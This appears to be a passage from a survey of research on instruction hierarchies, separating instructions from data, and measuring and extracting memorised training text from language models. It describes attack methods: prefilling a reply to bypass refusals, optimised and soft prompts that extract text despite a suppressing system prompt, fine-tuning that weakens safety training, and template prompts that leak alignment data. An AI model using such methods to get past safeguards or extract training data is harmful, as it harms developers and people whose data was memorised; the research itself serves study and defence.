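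The result depended on teaching the model when not to refuse. Some training tasks looked like forbidden requests but were harmless, and refusing them counted as failure. Without these tasks, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with them, the trained model got somewhat worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes another approach, penalising violations of higher-ranking instructions more heavily. It reports that models trained this way handle conflicts more accurately, and with far fewer needless refusals, than models given standard preference training.

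Determined attackers still succeeded some of the time. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. A second check, in which the model reviewed its own reply for violations, lowered the latter rate to 7.1%. An automated attacker that kept learning against the trained model also succeeded more and more often.

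### Separating instructions from data

Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as data so that the processor will not run anything stored there. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that language models have no such barrier. The word "delete" starts as the same vector, called its embedding, whether it appears in an operator's instruction or a stranger's email. The model has to work out from the role markers and the surrounding text whether to act on it.

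A model can misjudge who is speaking even when the markers are correct. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models internally represent the speaker, and found that the style of the text had more influence than the marker when the two pointed to different speakers. Similarly, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) described models that internally give too much weight to a user's request, despite training to put the system message first.

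ASIDE rotates the embedding of each data token by a quarter turn. It groups the numbers in the embedding into pairs and replaces every pair (*a*, *b*) with (−*b*, *a*). The rotated embedding contains the same information, but it also marks the token as data from the first layer onward. Developers then fine-tune the model to use this difference.

To measure separation, Zverev and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction when it is in the instruction part but not when it is in the data part. On six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 points over ordinary fine-tuning with role markers, with little change in usefulness. The training data contained no attacks. The average success rate of hidden instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test,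 but only from 45% to 36% on another.

The method also requires software to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do this by treating every incoming message as data. A general assistant often can't, because a user may paste in a document and ask the assistant to follow the steps in it. The document is then both data and instructions, and no fixed label for it is right for every request.

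### What a provider gains by restricting prompts

Role markers protect an operator only if other people cannot write them. Training teaches a model to give more influence to text with a privileged marker, so *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement. In a hosted product, customers send messages and the provider's software adds the markers. The software can also remove imitation markers from a customer's text, which was one of the defences that weakened many-shot jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. The provider can keep the system message for trusted developers in the same way. (Control of the template also affects attempts to extract training data.)

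Many refusals begin in the opening words of a reply, so it helps to prevent callers from writing those words. With the invented figures used earlier, a caller who could write them would cut the refusal rate from 98% to 10%. A caller who can't, as with Anthropic's newer models, has to get the model to produce the opening itself.

These restrictions do not apply to people who run a model on their own computers. Their software assembles the token sequence, so they can write in any role, leave out the safety prompt or begin the reply however they like. They can also use soft prompts, change the hidden states or fine-tune the weights, and they could skip ASIDE's rotation. Training a model to obey its system message does not protect against them, because they write that message. A company that offers an open model through its own website can still restrict what its customers send, but anyone can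 avoid those restrictions by downloading the same weights and running the model themselves.

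## How to tell memorised text from predictable text

A language model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorised it. The passage may be easy to predict, or the prompt may have supplied it. A model can also output text that was not in its training data, as GPT-2 did with a newspaper article from 2025 when researchers controlled its input vectors. Output that matches the training data is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the same method rarely produces comparable text from outside that data.

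### Matches that prove nothing

Cooper and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a deliberately bad test. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries and told it to repeat them exactly. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries dated after its training data ended. The model was copying from the prompt, so the 70.1% is not evidence of memorisation.

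A test for memorisation must exclude more than requests to repeat a text, because other prompts can also supply the text in less obvious ways. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. A request to repeat the text doesn't count, since it contains the whole text and so is not shorter than it. An optimisation program searches for the shortest prompt that works, which may be gibberish. By this measure, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations.

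Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for false positives using random token strings and sentences from news articles published after the models were trained. The program never found a prompt shorter than the text it was supposed to produce. However, they ran these checks only on Pythia models, and neither kind of text resembles a famous quotation.

Cooper and colleagues made a closer comparison on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that makes the model produce a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, about missing all the shots you don't take. They also found a 22-token prompt that makes it produce a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, who made the remark in 2026, long after the model was trained. Llama 2 cannot have memorised Brunson's remark, so finding a prompt shorter than the text it produces does not establish that the model memorised Gretzky's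 line, though it may well have.

The Brunson prompt was only one token shorter than the remark and contained several of its words. The researchers had also relaxed the rule for success, accepting an average probability of 0.9 per token instead of requiring the model to produce the exact text under greedy decoding. At that average, the whole remark has a probability of about 9%. This single case shows that the method can produce a false positive, but not how often it does.

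### The standard test

A common form of the prefix and suffix test uses a 50-token prefix, a 50-token suffix, greedy decoding and an exact match. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) calls this discoverable extraction. The lengths vary between studies, and prefixes range from 32 to 500 tokens.

A long suffix makes coincidence less likely. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) gives the accepted minimum as 50 tokens, about 37 English words. Cooper criticises a recent paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting matches of only five words. In that study, researchers gave fine-tuned models detailed plot summaries of book excerpts and had them write each excerpt 100 times. They counted any five-word run that appeared anywhere in the book, and reported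 that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

These outputs contained about 100 times as much text as the book, so short phrases had many chances to match by coincidence. The summaries could also leak names, events and wording. The researchers removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a matching phrase from separate words in the summary. Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. Without a test on unseen books, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is also genuine extraction.

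Greedy decoding can also cause a test to miss memorised text. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The correct next token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose another and the rest of the text diverged. If the model had chosen the correct token there, it would have ranked every remaining token of the suffix first. With random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, but the standard test would still record a failure to extract it.

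### Counting attempts

Hayes and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let $p_z$ be the chance that one attempt produces the exact suffix, and *p* the desired chance of at least one success in *n* attempts. All *n* attempts fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$, so the number of attempts must satisfy

$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

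If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of at least one success. The tester can calculate $p_z$ without making these attempts by running the model once over the prefix and the true suffix.

The amount of text extracted depends heavily on the test. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of a set of 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B, whose training data included the Enron collection. Random sampling with unlimited attempts extracted 9.04%. But greedy decoding can also overstate what a user would see. When a passage counted as extracted only if success was 99.9% certain, random sampling needed about 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate. The test can also change how models rank. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, while random sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo.

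*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to models that fill in missing tokens in varying order instead of writing from left to right. The order affects the probability of an exact match, so the paper averages it over several runs.

With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage it never memorised. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 unseen emails from a collection for testing spam filters. For 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the unseen ones, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the email within 500,000 attempts. The gap suggests memorisation, but the two collections may differ in how predictable their emails are. The check also set no threshold for how high a probability must be to count as evidence of memorisation.

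### A threshold based on unseen text

Cooper and colleagues turned this kind of check into a formal test. The passages under test are the candidates, and the unseen passages are the controls. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the candidates, such as passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of training.
2. Choose controls in the same way from text the model cannot have seen, such as later Wikipedia entries. They should match the candidates in source, format, length and anything else that affects predictability.
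3. Fix the model, the way of prompting it, the decoding method and the acceptable rate of false positives.
4. Score every passage in the same way, for example by the probability of its exact suffix.
5. Claim memorisation only for candidates that score higher than a threshold set by the controls.

The threshold comes from a ranking. For a candidate *s* and *N* controls, the conformal p-value is

$$\hat p(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as } s}{N+1}$$

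A small p-value means that hardly any unseen passages score as high as the candidate. The tester claims memorisation if the p-value is at most the chosen false-positive rate, α.

Suppose there are 19 controls, and the four highest score 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The tester accepts a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Candidate's score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
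| 0.40 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% | Memorised |
| 0.12 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% | Memorised |
| 0.08 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | No claim |
| 0.06 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% | No claim |

The threshold is therefore 0.08, the second-highest control score, and a candidate must score above it to pass. In general, the threshold is the *K*th-highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down.

If a candidate were an unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, apart from ties. It passes only in the top two places, so the chance of a false positive is at most 2/20, or 10%. This limit holds however the scores are distributed and whatever makes a passage easy to produce. For example, if a prompt tells the model to repeat a passage, the controls score as high as the candidates and the threshold rises with them.

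The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, no p-value can be below 5%. With 5,000 controls and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, which guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 5/5,001.

That guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. The true false-positive rate is above 5/5,001 (about 0.1%) for about 44% of sets, but it is at most 0.18% for 95% of all sets. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tested 5,000 unseen passages at this rate should expect about five false claims. To keep the chance of any false claim among 5,000 candidates below 0.1%, the simplest correction would require about five million controls.

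### Short and long suffixes on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, this time using the base model. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data's cutoff. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix, and the suffix had either 10 or 50 tokens.

| Measure | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
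| Training passages completed with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

(The last two rows use random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens.)

For 10-token suffixes, 1.84% is about 24% of 7.54%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. All the candidates were in the training data, so "false positive" here means a match of the kind the model also produces for unseen text. The comparison gives the proportion of false positives but cannot identify which passages they are.

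Short suffixes produce more matches than long ones, but each match is weaker evidence of memorisation. Many ten-token suffixes are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 95% to be distinguished from unseen text. An unseen 50-token suffix almost never has a probability of even one in 100,000, so a memorised one can be identified at a probability far below 95%. With greedy decoding, short suffixes appeared to reveal ten times as much memorisation as long ones, but at the same false-positive rate, the long ones revealed about two and a half times as much as the short ones.

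### Testing a whole book

A publisher or author may want to know how much of one particular book a model has memorised, which a sample of passages from many sources cannot show. Cooper and colleagues instead scored every 50-token stretch of a book, moving along in small steps, and did the same for a later book by the same author. They first removed quotations from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which a model could easily have memorised. They then took the highest score in the later book, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used the result as the threshold.

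These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B. All four books in the first column were in its training data.

| Book | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
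| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of memorisation, because it is the product of 50 token probabilities and corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token. Much of *The Da Vinci Code* was that predictable, but no 50-token stretch of Dan Brown's own new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* was.

This version of the test has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the stretches overlap and come from one book instead of a random sample. A score barely above the threshold is weak evidence. But most of the result does not depend on such scores, since with thresholds 100,000 times as high, the shares were still 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. By contrast, the model apparently memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*,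 although it trained on that book.

### Memorised but not extractable

At a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, a 95% chance of producing a passage takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a passage should count as extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

- Its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison.
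- A fixed procedure produces it within a realistic number of attempts, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The number of attempts and δ depend on the purpose. With 100,000 attempts and a 95% chance of success, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, while 68.5% was memorised. Allowing up to five token edits in each 50-token suffix raised the extractable share to 18.7%.

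How much text can be extracted depends on the method as well as the model. A search that follows many likely continuations at once recovered 10.4% of the book word for word, using about as much computation as 20 random attempts. This included 1.8% of the book that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

A failed extraction shows only that a particular method did not produce the passage. The model may have memorised it but give it too low a probability for that method to produce it, or a different prompt might work. Failure also does not show that the passage was absent from the training data, as *Killer Instinct* illustrates. The false-positive guarantee does not limit how many memorised passages the test misses.

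Developers can also suppress an output without removing what produced it. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a system prompt that told Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations. The model then declined to give one, but an optimised prompt still made it produce the quotation, and this prompt was nearly the same length as the one needed without the system prompt. They also fine-tuned a small model, Phi-1.5, on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5% of them. After 16 steps, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but optimised prompts shorter than the answers still elicited a considerable share of them. The researchers did not test unseen answers for comparison, so some of these successes may have come from the optimised prompts and not from memory.

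### Choosing the controls

It is hard to decide what a model has never seen, because its training data can contain parts of a text without containing an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token training sequences that the models could complete exactly. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. When the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the sequences, this fell to about 1%.

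Many of the remaining completions had near-copies elsewhere in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a smaller OLMo 2 model and found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate, which tends to exist in many slightly different versions.

Liu and colleagues conclude that overlap with the training data is a poor definition of what a model has seen. Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy should count as training data, so completing one is memorisation rather than evidence against that definition. They also point out that a matched comparison already allows for simple patterns if the controls contain similar ones. These replies address most of the natural cases, but they work less well for an artificial one. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on specially built data,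 including short fragments of a text, until it could complete the whole text. A rule that looks for near-copies of full passages could still class that text as unseen.

If the controls accidentally include training data, the test undercounts memorised text, because memorised controls raise the threshold. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain older text. Removing those 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% for 50-token suffixes at the strictest possible false-positive rate, about 0.02%.

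Poorly matched controls can cause the opposite error. If the candidates were software licences and the controls were passages from new novels, the licences would score higher even if the model had never seen them. The threshold would be too low, and the real false-positive rate could be far above the guaranteed rate. The same applies when matches are scored more loosely, such as by meaning instead of exact words, since texts on some subjects vary little.

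Sometimes no close match exists. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to use other recent mysteries or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable if the tester reports it and limits the claim accordingly. A high score would then show that the model predicts the story better than it predicts recent mysteries, but some of the difference might come from Conan Doyle's style, which the model could have learned from his other stories.

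## Experiments on extracting training data from open models

When one prompt fails to extract a training passage, another may still succeed. With an open model, researchers can test this by keeping the weights fixed, changing only the prompt and counting how many training passages the model reproduces. If the training data is also public, they can check every output against it.

### Soft prompts that raise or lower extraction

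In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023) trained soft prompts both to increase and to reduce the extraction of memorised text. They used GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and 15,000 passages from its training data, the public Pile dataset. Each passage was split into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. To increase extraction, they trained a soft prompt on 14,000 passages by minimising the model's loss on the suffixes. They then put this prompt in front of the other 1,000 prefixes and counted how many suffixes the model reproduced exactly.

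Without a soft prompt, the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 45.0% of the suffixes under greedy decoding. A soft prompt of 100 vectors raised this to 54.3%. For the model with 125 million parameters, the rate rose from 16.9% to 25.8%. Longer soft prompts added little, but a search that followed 20 likely continuations at once raised the larger model's rate to 61.4%. The soft prompt made less difference when the prefix was long, perhaps because a long prefix already identifies the passage.

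The passages in this benchmark are probably unusually easy to extract, so these rates don't represent ordinary training data. OLMo 2 32B, a far larger model, completed only 0.74% of 50-token suffixes in the Wikipedia experiment described earlier.

The soft prompt is unlikely to have stored the missing suffixes, because it was the same for all 1,000 test passages and its training did not include them. But it may steer the model towards a certain kind of text, which could also help it complete text of that kind that it never trained on. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an older model that did not train on the Pile, gives a rough idea of how predictable the suffixes are. It completed 1.9% of them, so most of GPT-Neo's 45.0% probably does come from memory. It is less certain how much of the extra 9.3 points comes from memory.

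Ozdayi and colleagues trained a single vector that an operator can place before every incoming prompt to reduce extraction. The optimiser adjusted the vector to raise the model's loss on a training suffix when that loss was below a chosen target, θ, and to lower it when it was above. With θ set to 1, the larger model's extraction rate fell from 45.0% to 1.0%.

The vector also made the model slightly worse at predicting other text, as measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. The vector raised perplexity on unseen text from 9.2 to 10.8, or by 16.9%. A milder setting, with θ at 0.5, raised it only to 9.8 but left 10.8% of the suffixes extractable.

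The vector makes memorised text harder to extract without removing it. At a loss of 1, the average probability per token is about 0.37, and a 50-token suffix has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². In the book comparisons described earlier, a probability that low could still be evidence of memorisation. Ozdayi and colleagues did not test the defence against their own attack, which requires access to the model itself. The defence assumes that outsiders can only send text to the operator's server, and anyone with access to the model could leave out the protective vector.

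Later researchers refined the attack. *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting* (2024) generates a different soft prompt for each prefix. In *CoSPED*, Yang, Fok and Thing (2025) reached an extraction rate of 65.2% on 50-token suffixes. Their new training objectives contributed only a small part of this, since the ordinary loss already gave 61.2% in their set-up and the best combination of objectives gave 64.9%. They also reduced extraction to 1.6% by editing the model's weights. Unlike a protective prompt, such an edit stays in place when someone downloads the model. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes ProPILE, a tool that uses soft prompts to test whether models have memorised personal information.

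### The same prefixes with a document in front

Search systems often place a retrieved document before the user's text. If the model relies on the document, it might draw less on its memory. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), using 50,000 prefixes from web pages in the Pile. They scored each suffix with no document, with the most relevant document in a collection of about 68,000, and with the least relevant one. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and OLMo 2 7B.

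They counted a 32-token suffix as extractable if the logarithm of its probability was above −16. At that threshold, the average probability is about 0.61 per token, and the probability of the whole suffix is about one in nine million. An attacker would need about six million attempts for an even chance of producing it. They set the threshold low to include borderline cases.

The table adds up the three models' results when a relevant document came before the prefix, using the set sizes and overlaps that Satvaty and colleagues report.

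| Prefix length | Extractable without a document | Still extractable with one | No longer extractable | Newly extractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 247 | 190 | 57 | 23 |
| 64 tokens | 994 | 922 | 72 | 61 |
| 128 tokens | 1,812 | 1,750 | 62 | 81 |

Most extractable passages stayed extractable, and the share that did rose from 77% with the shortest prefixes to 97% with the longest. The passages that changed status were mostly close to the threshold, and those far from it almost never changed. The document made 191 passages unextractable and 165 newly extractable. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses more often than it exposes, but in these totals that holds only for the two shorter prefix lengths, since the document exposed more passages than it suppressed with 128 tokens.

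Some individual changes were very large. One passage from a classified advertisement ended in standard text from a business directory. Llama 3 gave this ending a probability of about 6% with no document before the passage, and practically zero after a question about plotting statistical factors. The opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" was not extractable from a 32-token prefix alone, as its continuation had a probability of about one in 1.7 billion. After a document that discussed a word for someone who loves silence, the probability rose to about one in 6,700. The poem's opening lines also mention silence and quietness, so the document may have helped the model recognise the poem.

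Some newly extractable passages are not evidence of memorisation. In one published example, a forum post about a computer game, the suffix repeats text from the prefix word for word, so Falcon could have copied it from the prompt. Satvaty and colleagues could not exclude such cases because they used a fixed threshold, whereas the conformal test uses unseen text to set its threshold. Their comparison of the same passage under different prompts is still a valid way to measure how context changes the passage's probability.

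The chat template had a much larger effect than any document. When the researchers put the prefix in a user message and measured the probability of the suffix as the assistant's reply, extraction fell sharply in all three models. In the training data, the suffix came directly after the prefix, but the template puts a role marker between them. A low extraction rate in chat format may therefore mean only that the prompt no longer resembles the training text.

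### Opening the user's message and letting the model write it

The template can also help extract training data. Its special tokens usually first appear in post-training, so a model may associate them with examples from that stage. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 13B only the tokens that open a conversation and the user's first message. With no message to answer, the model wrote one itself, often followed by a reply. An earlier method, Magpie, had used such prompts to create new training data, and Barbero and colleagues wanted to know how much of the output repeated existing training data.

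OLMo 2's developers have published the 939,000 examples used in its supervised fine-tuning. The researchers searched these for the closest example to each output, using two measures of similarity. String matching counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. An embedding model converts each whole text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The researchers counted an output as memorised if its string similarity was above 0.9 or its embedding similarity was above 0.95.

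String matching found almost no memorised examples among 100,000 outputs. Barbero and colleagues estimate that it missed at least nine-tenths of those found using embeddings. In one case, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan with the same interest rate, period and payment, but left out the multiple-choice options and the reasoning. A person would probably recognise the question as a copy, but its string similarity was only 0.43, compared with an embedding similarity of 0.97.

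Other matches above the embedding threshold are less convincing. One output was an instruction to round a list of numbers to powers of two, and its closest training example had nearly the same instructions but a different list. Another was a word problem about Emily, who was 54 inches tall last year and had grown more than her brother. In the training example, she was 55 inches tall and had a sister. A model could write such a problem from a pattern it had learned, without having memorised any particular example.

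Even unrelated texts can have a high embedding similarity. A question about the number of days between two dates scored 0.85 against one about the time a professor needs to mark projects. The average best match scored 0.892 when the prompt included the opening of the user's message and 0.857 when it contained only the token that starts a document. The template brought the outputs closer to the post-training data, but their average score was still well below the threshold.

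Closeness in embedding space alone doesn't prove that a model memorised an example. Barbero and colleagues set their threshold by reading samples, and they compared each output with 939,000 training examples, which made a close match more likely. Many of those examples are also variations on a few types of problem. The matched comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose would require keeping a random part of the data out of training. If the outputs were as close to those unseen examples as to the training examples, the model would have learned the type of problem rather than the examples.

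Barbero and colleagues use a broader definition of memorisation that includes patterns and templates, because they are also concerned with commercial value. A competitor who wants to copy a developer's post-training may not need exact examples. To test this, they collected about 930,000 outputs, filtered them with Gemini 2.5 and used them to fine-tune the base version of OLMo 2 7B. They trained another copy on the original data.

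The two models had similar scores on most benchmarks. The copy trained on extracted data scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73.8% for the one trained on the original data. On MMLU, a broad exam, the scores were 60.5% and 61.2%, and on harder mathematics they were 17.1% and 20.8%. The largest gap was in following instructions, where the copy trained on extracted data scored 50.3% and the other scored 66.2%. Barbero and colleagues suspect that the extracted data contained too few examples of that skill. Their comparison does not include the base model's scores before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much training on the extracted data improved the model.

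Data from reinforcement learning could also be extracted, which is more surprising because this training rewards a model's answers and does not teach it to predict the questions. Barbero and colleagues tested Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which was trained this way from Qwen2.5 7B on public mathematics problems. Given only the standard text that precedes each problem, the model sometimes wrote out a training question word for word, then reasoned about it and gave the correct answer.

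Many training questions had also become more likely than in the original Qwen model, with some rising from a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers offer a tentative explanation. Let *Q* be a question, *A* its answer, θ the weights before a training step and θ′ the weights after it. If the step has size η and makes *A* more likely after *Q*, it changes the probability of *Q* itself by approximately

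$$\log P_{\theta'}(Q) - \log P_{\theta}(Q) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(A \mid Q) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(Q)$$

One gradient is the direction in which the weights would move to make the answer more likely, and the other is the direction that would make the question more likely. If they point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning to answer the question also makes the model more likely to write the question. The same could happen in supervised fine-tuning, even though the loss usually leaves out the question.

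The exact copies are good evidence that the model can reproduce questions from this data set, though some of them may already have been in Qwen's own training data. The rise in probability is weaker evidence of memorisation, since unseen questions in the same style may have become more likely too. The researchers also extracted 57,000 problems from a model they had trained with reinforcement learning and used them to train a new model, which performed about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks.

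### What comes out without an attack

Extraction tests measure what training text a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract it, but not how often it reproduces such text otherwise. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) call the first a capability and the second a propensity, and measure both on the same models.

The researchers tested three base models with public training data: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (Comma with further training, mostly on Danish) and OLMo 3 32B. Each model generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings. Two settings used short sentences that did not appear in the training data, some of them everyday sentences and others from unseen sources that resembled the training data. The researchers then searched the entire training data for matches to the outputs, about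 six trillion tokens for OLMo 3.

The table gives the share of outputs containing at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data. DFM Decoder has two columns because the researchers searched its English and Danish data separately.

| Prompt | Comma | DFM Decoder, English data | DFM Decoder, Danish data | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
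| 50-token prefix from the training data | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| No prompt | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |

Ordinary sentences drew out far less training text than prefixes did. But with no prompt, the models reproduced at least as much as with prefixes in three of the four cases. The exception was DFM Decoder on English data, because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

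Barmina and colleagues summarise such comparisons in a single score. If $f_p$ is the rate without an attack and $f_c$ the rate with prefixes, then

$$\text{propensity} = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3, prompting with everyday sentences gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08, while using no prompt gives about 0.82. The score doesn't measure the total amount of reproduced text, so the researchers recommend reporting both rates with it.

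Most of the text the models produced without a prompt was not very sensitive. The researchers examined 100 matching outputs for each model and setting, concentrating on the longest matches. About half of Comma's were licences and code, and many of the rest were template pages. For OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder often wrote formulaic notices from Danish newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries. Such text tends to appear many times in the training data, and a model without a prompt may start with something common.

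Repeated text does not explain all of the long matches. The researchers did a separate count of long matches whose first 50 tokens appeared only once in the training data. Comma produced one of these in 6.6% of outputs without a prompt and 5.1% of outputs with a prefix. When the researchers excluded outputs that looked like code, OLMo 3's rate without a prompt fell from 41.4% to 8.7%, still above its 6.3% rate with prefixes.

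The usual prefix and suffix test would have missed most of these matches. Only 1.0–2.2% of the outputs from prefixes contained the true next 50 tokens of the same document, so most of the long matches came from elsewhere in the training data. Testing each prompt only once also understates how often everyday sentences can lead to a long match. When the models continued each sentence ten times, 3.3–7.2% of the sentences produced at least one.

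The search confirms that a passage is in the training data but not that the model memorised it. Barmina and colleagues did not use comparable unseen text to set their 50-token minimum. They did check the prompt sentences, which were not in the training data, and the matching stretches averaged only 6.5 to 8 tokens. The results cover only base models, and the short prompts are not a sample of real requests. Someone who asks for a document by its title or author, for example, may get more of it.

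### Models trained as assistants

Memorised text is harder to extract from models that have gone through post-training than from base models. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, tested both kinds of model with methods that need no passages from the training data. They used 500 prompts per method and counted outputs with at least 50 consecutive tokens that matched text in public training collections. One method used snippets from Wikipedia as prompts and another used random tokens. The strongest method used an optimisation program to search for prompts that left the model very uncertain about what came next, because the researchers had noticed that this uncertainty tended to precede memorised text.

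These are the results for the two versions of Llama 2 70B.

| Method | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia snippets | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Random tokens | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Optimised prompts | 22.2% | 1.2% |
| Random tokens after fine-tuning | Not tested | 2.4% |
| Optimised prompts after fine-tuning | Not tested | 3.0% |

Optimised prompts extracted about twice as much training data from the base model as random tokens did, but no more than random tokens did from the chat model. They did better on the chat model only after the researchers fine-tuned it to weaken its post-training. Even then, random tokens did nearly as well, with a rate of 2.4% compared with 3.0%, a difference of three outputs across 500 prompts. Most of the increase from 1.2% to 3.0% therefore came from changing the weights rather than from a better prompt.

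Fine-tuning combined with optimised prompts extracted exact matches in 2.8–6.0% of outputs across three chat models. Counting outputs in which up to ten of the 50 tokens differed raised the rate to 18.8% for Llama 3 70B. These looser matches are weaker evidence, since a model can produce much of a standard notice or product description without having memorised that particular one. Meta has not published the exact training data for the Llama models, so a match in a public collection makes it likely, but not certain, that the model saw the text.

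Models may still contain memorised text after post-training, despite the low extraction rates before fine-tuning. Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text a model memorised earlier, provided that the test excludes text from the fine-tuning data. A developer who tests an open model only with prompts may therefore greatly underestimate how much training data others can extract.

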